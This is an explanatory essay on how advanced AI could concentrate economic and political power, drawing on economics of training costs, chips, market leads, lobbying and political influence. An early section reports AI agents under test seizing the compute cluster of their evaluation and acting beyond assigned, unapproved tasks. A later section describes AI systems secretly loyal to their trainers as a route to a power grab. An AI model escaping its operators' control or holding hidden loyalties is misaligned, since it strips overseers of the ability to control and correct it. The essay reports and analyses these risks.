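# Concentrated power from advanced AI: the threat to democracy and the effect on legislative oversight

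## What the claim is and what would have to be true

Power is concentrated when a small group can make important decisions that others cannot block, punish or reverse. Some economists, AI researchers and technology executives argue that advanced artificial intelligence could concentrate power on a scale democracies have not faced, and that elections, courts and legislatures might then stop constraining those who hold it. They make two claims about this, one much larger than the other.

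The moderate claim is that AI companies and their owners already have outsized influence over elected governments. After the United States midterm elections of November 2026, the Business Times opinion article *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* complained that AI companies are the only industry that assesses the risks of its own products and decides when to release them. This is an overstatement, since American makers of dietary supplements don't need approval before sale either. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, by Sharma and Monalisa, argues that the problem is accountability, because voters can remove a government but not the companies competing for capital, which largely decide how fast to build AI. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* reports that delegates at the first Paris Summit Against International Oligarchy, also in November, discussed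 control over AI development alongside media ownership and the taxation of extreme wealth.

The extreme claim is that a handful of people might in future make all the important decisions about what happens next. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued for it in 2025 in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on which problems to spend their careers on. Voting could continue even then. On the group's podcast, Hadshar pictured a United States in which the candidate with the most generous handouts wins and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy, investment and what people come to believe.

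Some people building the technology take the possibility seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly described to his staff a scenario in which one developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and destroys its rivals' chips. He called it terrible and said that OpenAI must not lose ground. This account comes from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information based on unnamed sources.

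The extreme claim depends on systems more capable than any in use in late 2026, and experts disagree about how far off those are. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures that November, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He holds that AI has already automated mathematics, is starting to automate AI research, and will probably improve much faster within a year or two. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is firmer evidence than one expert's forecast. Christiano and Wiblin recount that AI agents OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers on which their evaluation ran. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, adds in his personal essay *These Parchment Barriers* that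 the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and used one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither foreseen nor approved. So AI agents can already combine their efforts on skilled work that nobody authorised. The hack doesn't show whether they could run a ministry or an army for an owner, and in this case the owner had lost control of them. Hadshar counts the fear of losing control in this way among the things that might deter a would-be ruler.

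### Markets, power and accountability

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in an industry. It can exist without political power. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, as Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, but Taiwan's government can still tax the company, regulate it and prosecute its managers. Conversely, a dictator can hold all the political power in a country of small farms and family shops, where markets are not concentrated.

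Democratic accountability is the ability of citizens to make rulers answer for what they do, and to remove them from office, through elections, courts, the press and the legislature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as how the people keep a government's goals in line with their own, because a government that acts against them loses office. Rulers can also control the people by restricting what they may say or do, and AI may help rulers more than it helps the people.

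Legislative oversight is a legislature's monitoring of the executive and regulated industries through hearings, subpoenas, reports, budgets and new laws. It provides much of the accountability between elections, and a country can lose it while still holding elections. If legislators cannot find out what a ministry or an AI company is doing, they cannot inform voters about it.

### The argument as a chain

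A good deal has to happen between a few firms building the best AI and a few people ruling. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A few people or organisations hold the most capable AI.
2. Holding it makes them very rich, or lets them do things that used to take thousands of employees.
3. They turn that wealth or capacity into political power.
4. The existing checks (voters, courts, legislatures, the press, rival firms and rival states) respond too late or too weakly.
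5. The result lasts.

The moderate claim requires only that AI makes some people rich and that wealth buys influence. For the extreme claim to be true, every step must hold in full, and any one of them could fail even if the others hold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, in arguments of this kind, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would have to give the whole chain a chance of about 17 per cent. But other routes may lead to the same outcome, so a weak step in this one does not refute the claim.

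Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 count cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. The field is small partly because such models are expensive to build. But the three companies are rivals and do not act as one group, and Hadshar allows that the number of leading firms could grow if performance came to depend less on expensive training and more on computation when the models are used.

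Capability does not bring wealth by itself either. If competition stays fierce, customers get smarter models and keep much of the gain. The other part of this step, the capacity to act, is more novel. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of projects that large have had to persuade many people that the work was good, or at least tolerable, but a leader with an AI workforce could proceed without doing so.

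Political spending gets the intended result in some cases and not in others. In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires, after opponents spent $378 million to defeat it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026). In the same election year Elon Musk put almost half a billion dollars into Republican campaigns, according to The Business Times, but the Democrats won sizeable majorities in both chambers of Congress. Neither result proves much, because we can't know how the votes would have gone without the money. Together they are a reason not to assume that wealth automatically brings political power.

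AI might also strengthen checks on power. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad scenario resembling Orwell's *1984*, and considers both possible.

The nearest historical case for judging whether such power would last is the British East India Company. Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column that appeared in Bulgarian translation, that the company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took its payments. Even so, after the Indian uprising of 1857 Britain nationalised the company and took its lands and army. This offers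 some reassurance that such power need not be permanent, but very little that it would be removed quickly. Almost 90 years earlier, the company had raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Hadshar thinks AI could be different because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. Human dictators also die, whereas a government run by AI systems might preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely.

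### Three routes to power, and how dispersed it still is

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours focuses on the step where AI capability turns into political power, and describes three ways this could happen. The first is a power grab, in which someone seizes or extends control over an institution by illegitimate means, for instance by using military AI systems that obey a single official, or systems secretly loyal to whoever trained them. The second is economic and requires no seizure. A company or country could grow so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it, or AI firms could come to pay most of the taxes, which would remove a self-interested reason for governments to look after their citizens. The third, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it, through secrecy, the speed of change, biased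 AI advisers or deliberate persuasion campaigns.

The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these matters most. She worries mainly about the three combined, because wealth helps someone prepare a power grab and a confused public makes it easier both to amass wealth and to seize power. She calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and says epistemic interference is the least studied of the three and probably could not produce the extreme outcome alone. Even a successful coup in one country would fall short of that outcome, because no single government today makes all the important decisions.

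Her baseline is a world in which power is very unequal but still widely spread. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them. But global income inequality is falling, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, about 0.6 per cent of the world output of $110 trillion. Even that overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods Walmart bought from other firms. These figures are from 2025, and the one for the three richest men is out of date, since The Business Times was calling Musk the first trillionaire by late 2026.

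Hadshar writes that the extreme outcome "certainly doesn't seem inevitable", mainly because almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful now. AI capabilities may also level off, automated AI research may give no developer a lasting lead, and ordinary regulation may spread the gains. Society might adapt, but she thinks progress could be too fast for that.

Stead and Hobbs divide the subject by stage, whereas Hadshar divides it by method. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as having three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their threshold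 is lower than Hadshar's in one respect, because a group can disempower most people without deciding everything.

The most important difference is how they treat permanence. Hadshar treats entrenchment as a likely consequence of extreme concentration and part of what would make it so harmful. Stead and Hobbs include it in the definition, so a clique that ruled for fifteen years and then fell would not count. Their definition suits a study of worst cases but is too strict for questions about legislatures, because a parliament that loses the power to check a president or a company for a decade has suffered a serious loss even if a later parliament regains it.

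### Who the few might be

The obvious candidates for holding concentrated power are the leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These leaders have first access to whatever their companies build. Heads of government are also candidates. They already command the state's force and budget, but their need for other people has limited them. Dean Ball observes that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could end that dependence. Military officials are candidates too, because some of them would control the weapons.

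An ordinary investor in SpaceX or OpenAI would have a claim on the profits but very little say in how the company is run. Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that SpaceX, which has absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, gives Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the voting power of ordinary ones, enough for a clear majority of votes. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation with a 26 per cent stake can appoint and remove the company's directors.

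nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, attaches numbers to the candidates. This pseudonymous author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, on two assumptions: that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Heads of government figure in most of that risk. The likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader come to only about 8 per cent in total, since any such company would first have to overcome its own government, which would probably notice the threat and could put an end to it. The percentages are gut estimates, combined with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates too, so the reasoning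 behind the ranking is worth more than the figures.

If the ranking is right, a remedy against one candidate can easily strengthen another. In this account, a watchful and powerful state restrains company leaders, but most of the remaining danger comes from the state itself. Hadshar likewise concludes that more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for an official to do so. Emergencies make the problem worse because, as *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out, states have historically used them to expand their authority past the normal democratic checks. Regulators may also find a few large firms easier to watch than many small ones, in which case closer supervision would come with a more concentrated industry.

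The trade-off also works in reverse. A law that protects AI companies from interference by ministers also protects the people who run them. Moving votes from founders to ordinary shareholders would weaken the founders but give investors who want returns more influence over safety decisions. If a head of government and a leading company act together, neither restrains the other, leaving the legislature, the courts and the voters to restrain both.

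## Why advanced AI might end up in few hands

The argument starts from the idea that a few people or organisations will hold the most capable AI. Economists have studied this step more closely than the later ones, because it involves familiar questions about costs, suppliers and competitors. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe several forces that favour a small number of firms, but they also found fierce competition in the market at the time.

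### The cost of training and the cost of use

Training a general-purpose model is expensive, but using it is cheap. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computation for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A year later, OpenAI was charging $1 for its GPT-4o model to produce 100,000 tokens (roughly syllables) of text. A developer pays for training only once, so its average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each user. To break even in the first year, a company with 10 million users needs $105 from each of them, while one with 100 million needs only $15. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, which spreads the cost of training over many lines of business.

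An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Training costs push AI toward natural monopoly, because two developers with half the market each must both pay for training. The number of developers that can survive depends on how much customers pay beyond running costs. If that amount is $30 billion a year and a place at the frontier costs each firm $5 billion a year, there is room for six firms. If the cost then triples every year while the money available only doubles, there is room for four firms after one year and two after two years.

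Spending on computation for frontier AI systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years, according to a study that Korinek and Vipra cite. If the cost of a model rose at that pace from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, one model would cost about $350 billion in 2030, which hardly any company could finance. Korinek and Vipra report predictions, made by 2024, that the trend would continue for at least another three to five years. They expect the growth to slow eventually, since no sector can outgrow the economy forever, but they do not say when, or whether costs or revenues will rise faster.

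The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think the costs of developing and running frontier AI are small relative to the market. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. On those figures, training costs would not keep rivals out. But the comparison omits much of what a frontier developer spends, including research and work on the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that these companies were losing a lot of money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. A company has to keep making that investment to stay at the frontier, so it is part of the cost of competing there.

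### Chips, talent and data

Developers also need specialised chips, which money alone may not buy quickly. In February 2024 analysts at Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. Korinek and Vipra expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck for years, although high profits and government subsidies were drawing new investment into chipmaking.

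Talented researchers tend to go where the chips and other talented researchers are, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away. Universities struggle to keep the people who would train the next generation. The share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. But staff can leave and start rivals, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Musk's xAI reached third place in a widely used ranking of models within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Only billionaires can spend that much, however, so this openness does little to disperse power.

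Data could give the leading developer a self-reinforcing advantage. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters for AI developers, as it did for internet platforms, although user data is not the main source of improvement. Social networks also grew because each new member made them more useful to existing members. This mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people joining. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the data loop can instead favour firms that have fallen behind if each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before.

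Goldstein and Salib consider user data almost irrelevant. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends on how many good practice environments a company's engineers can build. This reduces the worry that companies with the most users will pull ahead by training on their data, but it makes engineers and chips more important, and the largest companies have most of both. Some companies also have an advantage in existing archives. Google trains on YouTube and xAI on posts from X. A 2024 study found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so a newcomer may no longer be able to collect what early developers took freely.

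Korinek and Vipra compare the danger of concentration in AI to the history of internet platforms. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor. The losses drove most of them out, and the one or few that remained earned monopoly profits. Fierce competition among AI companies today could therefore be an early stage of concentration.

### Ownership across chips, cloud and models

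A company is vertically integrated when it owns several stages of production, as Google does: it designs its own AI chips, rents out computing through its cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Contracts and investments can have a similar effect. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud supplier, and was also developing competing models. The two thought Microsoft could use that position to stifle OpenAI. OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals. Microsoft also hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, alongside a $650 million licensing deal, so an independent competitor largely disappeared without a formal takeover.

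Integration can also bring competition to a stage of the supply chain that lacked it. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips challenge Nvidia, and a firm that makes its own chips does not pay another firm's mark-up. But they deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their main analysis, and they agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Their conclusion is therefore limited as evidence about power, because a company that controls scarce chips has some influence over who can build models at all.

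Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when one firm pulls ahead even if the number of firms stays the same. The available shares for AI come from different years. They also cover only the largest firms, so the index values in the table are minimums.

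| Market | Shares (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Example: five equal firms | 20 each | 2,000 |
| Example: three unequal firms | 50, 30 and 20 | 3,800 |
| Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39, Microsoft 30, Google 7 | at least 2,470 |
| Businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 88 together | at least 2,580 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC about 90 | at least 8,100 |
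| Data-centre graphics processors, early 2024 | Nvidia 98 | at least 9,600 |

Chips are far more concentrated than models, even allowing for the Nvidia figure's age and its omission of Google's own chips. The index also depends on which companies are counted as one firm. Microsoft's AI products in 2023 ran on OpenAI's models, and treating the two companies as one would raise that year's score from at least 2,470 to at least 4,810. The index doesn't measure how long the leading firm is likely to stay ahead.

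### How long a lead lasts

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader and saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models. By November 2024 they reported that 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. When people compared answers side by side, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. They still thought the underlying forces favoured concentration, but OpenAI's clear lead had disappeared in little over a year.

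Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, and no later model has kept it for much more than three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Some of those changes were probably one company replacing its own model, since Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between labs. This turnover is good evidence against a single dominant developer but weaker evidence against a small dominant group, because the same few companies could keep trading the lead.

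Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give many more people access to the technology. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Other evidence points to a longer delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, the delay was a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

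Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why followers should be able to keep up with the leading AI developer. First, better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so a developer that waits a year pays roughly 35 per cent of what the leader paid. Second, performance rises slowly with computation. If a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would have an error only 12 per cent higher. But a small difference in error can determine whether a model completes a task, so the follower's product may be worth much less.

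Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was somewhat behind OpenAI's best model at the time but far better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method without repeating the work.

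Customers have gained from falling prices. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, according to Korinek and Vipra. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. They describe this as an eightfold fall over about eight months, but Epoch dates o3's release to April, which would make the period less than four months.

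### Whether some market power does good

Goldstein and Salib argue that a modest amount of market power may help innovation. Patents work on the same principle: inventors invest more if they can profit from an invention before others copy it. Goldstein and Salib read the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, as showing that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. A market with about four firms at the frontier and cheap imitators close behind might be near that level. The leaders earn high profits for a few months and must then invent something better. Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should leave market power in AI alone for now.

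*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) makes a broader case for large firms, arguing that mergers in technology industries such as hard drives and cloud computing have often come with more research, and that start-ups innovate in the hope that a large company will buy them. But we can learn little from findings on hard drives about an industry whose product may speed up its own research.

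These arguments are fairly persuasive about prices, quality and the pace of invention, but they do not settle how much power the firms would have. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds profit margins to about 1 per cent. Each company would make a profit of around $100 billion, roughly what Apple or Google can make now, and most of the gains would go to the rest of society. Goldstein and Salib still describe such companies as immensely powerful. A firm that runs a large part of the economy could have enormous influence through the services it provides, even if it kept little of the money.

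Waiting half a year for a cheaper version of an AI system is a minor inconvenience for a customer, but a country whose rival has much better cyber weapons for that long could suffer serious damage before it caught up.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Competition might end if AI became good enough at AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the lab with the best internal models develops the next ones faster and pulls further ahead. At the extreme, a model that improved itself without human help could leave its developer with a monopoly. They note that this would happen only if further progress did not become harder too quickly.

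A simple formula shows why the condition matters. Let A be a lab's AI capability, and suppose it improves at the rate kAᵖ, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. Two labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other. In every case the follower stays six months behind, but the meaning of those six months changes:

- If p is below 1, progress gets harder faster than AI improves, and the leader's proportional advantage shrinks.
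- If p equals 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by the same proportion.
- If p is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and the advantage becomes larger and larger.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought illustrate accelerating economic growth by supposing that output at time t is e^(t²) and that one group is one period ahead of another. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other group's after one period and about 150 times as large after two. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would keep it 2.7 times as large throughout. So a short, stable lag between AI developers does not rule out a lead in capability or output that keeps growing. If progress began to accelerate, open-weight models could become far less useful as a counterweight even if they stayed four months behind.

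So far the Epoch index shows no clear sign of this. Its frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and the gap to open-weight models is only slightly wider than the three months and 7 points that Epoch AI estimated earlier. But nobody knows how many index points correspond to a doubling of research speed, so AI capabilities could be improving at an accelerating rate even though the index is rising in a straight line. Direct evidence on research is also hard to interpret. Korinek and Vipra mention that by 2024 AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, but writing code faster may not speed up research as much, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and for the chips to run them on.

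MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI could replace human researchers, total AI research effort would grow so quickly that a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, even allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment. Even if they are right, one developer would not necessarily keep the benefits, since rivals would have their own research systems and could hire the leader's staff or copy its methods. Copying is now harder, though. Korinek and Vipra observe that most labs shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition has since ended the practice.

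### Keeping the best models back

A leading AI company that sells its best model lets rivals use it in their own research. The company can keep more of its advantage by reserving the model for its own staff or chosen partners.

Developers can have good safety reasons for giving selected partners access to a model before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in the Project Glasswing programme were using it to find and repair flaws before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them.

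If so, early access was valuable, and giving it to defenders first was sensible. But it also meant that a private company decided who could use a powerful cyber tool first. Someone with bad intentions and the same head start could have kept the vulnerabilities secret and exploited them. Early access can also have commercial value. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before others, which Korinek and Vipra say gave them an advantage over their competitors.

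Restricted release also makes the figures on competition less reassuring, because outsiders can only compare the models they can test. If a company used a much better model internally for six months, public rankings would show its rivals level with it until it released the model.

### From a lead in AI to a large share of the economy

Even a lasting lead in AI would have to raise a country's or company's output before it gave that country or company a dominant economic position. Suppose one country or company starts with 1 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. At that rate, its output would match the rest of the world's combined in just under 20 years.

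| Years | Actor's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 52% |

For the first decade, the actor would look like a successful but ordinary competitor. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 15 per cent growth, the actor would need about 42 years to reach half. No company today has even the starting 1 per cent, so the example fits a country better than a firm. At the example's original growth rate, a company that began with 0.1 per cent would need about 30 years. The example also assumes that nobody taxes the actor heavily, breaks it up or seizes its assets.

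MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three quarters of them do so and the rest make other goods, the stock of factories grows by about 32 per cent a year. They think robots could eventually make growth much faster, with output doubling in months. They also recognise that more output does not always mean more economic value. American agriculture became vastly more productive over the twentieth century but shrank to less than 1 per cent of the economy, because people did not want correspondingly more food. If an actor flooded the world with cheap goods, their prices could likewise collapse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore describe an expansion in physical production and make no equivalent claim about measured GDP.

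The assumption that everyone else keeps growing at 3 per cent is much harder to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one country might waive its planning rules and soon have most of the world's industry, or that a leader could use a temporary advantage to secure minerals, energy sites and patents before others saw their value. They do not estimate how likely either is. Other countries would have strong reasons to relax their own rules and buy or copy the technology. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, so a lead in physical capacity could last longer than a lead in software, but 20 years is a long time to keep everyone else out. If the rest of the world reached the same growth rate after three years, the actor's share would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent and stop there. A three-year lead would matter far more if growth kept accelerating.

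## How a few rich firms turn money into political influence

A company can influence a government long before it dominates an economy, if it has money for lobbyists and campaigns and a good reason to spend it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why companies have a stronger reason to spend it when their industry has few firms.

Suppose a rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry, and the campaign to get it would cost $150 million. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains $250 million from the rule, so one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still net $100 million. If it has twenty equal firms, each gains $50 million, and a firm that paid alone would lose $100 million. All twenty would profit if they split the cost at $7.5 million each. But the rule helps every firm whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the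 others pay, and the campaign may never start. In this example, a firm profits from paying alone only if the industry has six or fewer equal firms.

Four firms may also wait for one another to pay, but they can easily see who is holding back. The size of the firms matters as well as their number. If one of the twenty firms had 30 per cent of the market, it would gain $300 million and could sensibly pay the whole cost itself. Customers are in the weakest position, because if the rule costs 100 million people $10 each, hardly any of them will think it worth spending an evening to oppose it.

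This logic favours frontier AI developers because there are few of them. But it applies only to goals the firms share, and the largest AI companies disagree about regulation.

### How market power and political power can feed each other

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, described a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence. A firm uses its profits to gain political influence, uses the influence to get rules that hold back competitors, and spends some of the extra profit on more influence. Zingales thought the strength of this loop depended on conditions such as campaign finance law, the media market, and the independence of prosecutors and courts. He wanted a balance in which neither the state nor large firms had too much power. AIER, a free-market think tank, objects that he overlooked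 the possibility of governments taking effective control of corporations. That possibility matters for AI too, since a government can pressure companies by granting or refusing contracts and permits.

*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) presents a mathematical model of two competing firms, one of which has better technology. A self-interested policymaker can set a technical standard that only the leader meets, which shuts the other firm out of the market. The leader then earns monopoly profits and passes part of them to the policymaker. Its technical lead thus brings it political protection, which helps it extend that lead. In the model, this feedback loop has a limit.

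The policymaker's own interests limit how far it will protect the leading firm. Suppose protection adds $10 billion to the leader's profits while the follower is close behind, and the policymaker receives a fifth of this, or $2 billion. If the leader gets so far ahead that few customers would choose the follower anyway, protection might add only $1 billion, and the policymaker's share would fall to $200 million. The policymaker would then do better to remove the standard that protects the leader and let the follower catch up, so that protection becomes valuable again. Foarta and colleagues call this managed competition.

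It doesn't help customers much. The leader foresees what will happen if it gets too far ahead, so it stops investing just before that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly with stagnant technology, usually at a lower level than under permanent protection. In a variation where a follower leaves the market for good after being shut out for long enough, the policymaker has less leverage and investment eventually recovers, but the leader still ends up with a monopoly.

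Frontier AI currently looks nothing like this stagnant monopoly, since a new AI model takes the lead every couple of months. Foarta and colleagues' model is somewhat reassuring about power, because the policymaker in it never comes under the firm's control. But it assumes that the policymaker can always restore competition, and that firms want only protection from each other. An AI company might also want government contracts, lower taxes or a different policymaker.

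### What mergers do to lobbying

Free riding is one reason competitors may lobby less. Another is that competition between them passes part of the gain from a favourable rule on to customers. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) model this in *Political Power and Market Power*. For illustration, suppose the price of a product is $13 minus $1 for every unit sold, and each unit costs $1 to make. Two firms that choose their output separately earn $32 between them, whereas a merged firm earns $36. If a rule weakens foreign competitors so that customers will pay $3 more per unit, the two firms' combined profit rises to $50 and the merged firm's to $56.25. The rule is therefore worth $18 to the two firms, or $9 each, and $20.25 to the merged firm.

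To test the prediction, Cowgill and colleagues followed about 15,000 American companies from 1999 to 2017. They compared the merging firms' combined lobbying before and after each merger, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. Because companies choose when to merge, the researchers also ran a second analysis using waves of mergers across the economy to predict when a given company was likely to merge.

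After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. Trade associations also lobbied more. Merged firms were more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, by about 1.5 percentage points under the first method and 7 under the second. Such teams tend to last, and were active in 87 per cent of later half-years. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

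This is good evidence that consolidation increases the effort firms put into politics. Cowgill and colleagues found little support for two other explanations, that firms lobby to get the merger approved or that they face more political attacks afterwards. But they measured spending, not what it achieved, and $180,000 is a small sum for a large company. Their working paper had also not been peer reviewed. They cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that compared whole industries and found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying.

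### Whether money changes policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure who gets their way in American politics. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes and people richer than 90 per cent of Americans, and with the positions of major interest groups. Changes supported by one in five affluent people happened about 18 per cent of the time, rising to about 45 per cent for changes supported by four in five. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no separate effect.

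Critics used the same data to reach a milder conclusion. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two income groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle on 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle, because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. Peter Enns argued the same year that if the groups' opinions move together, policy will follow the middle's opinions even when politicians listen only to the rich.

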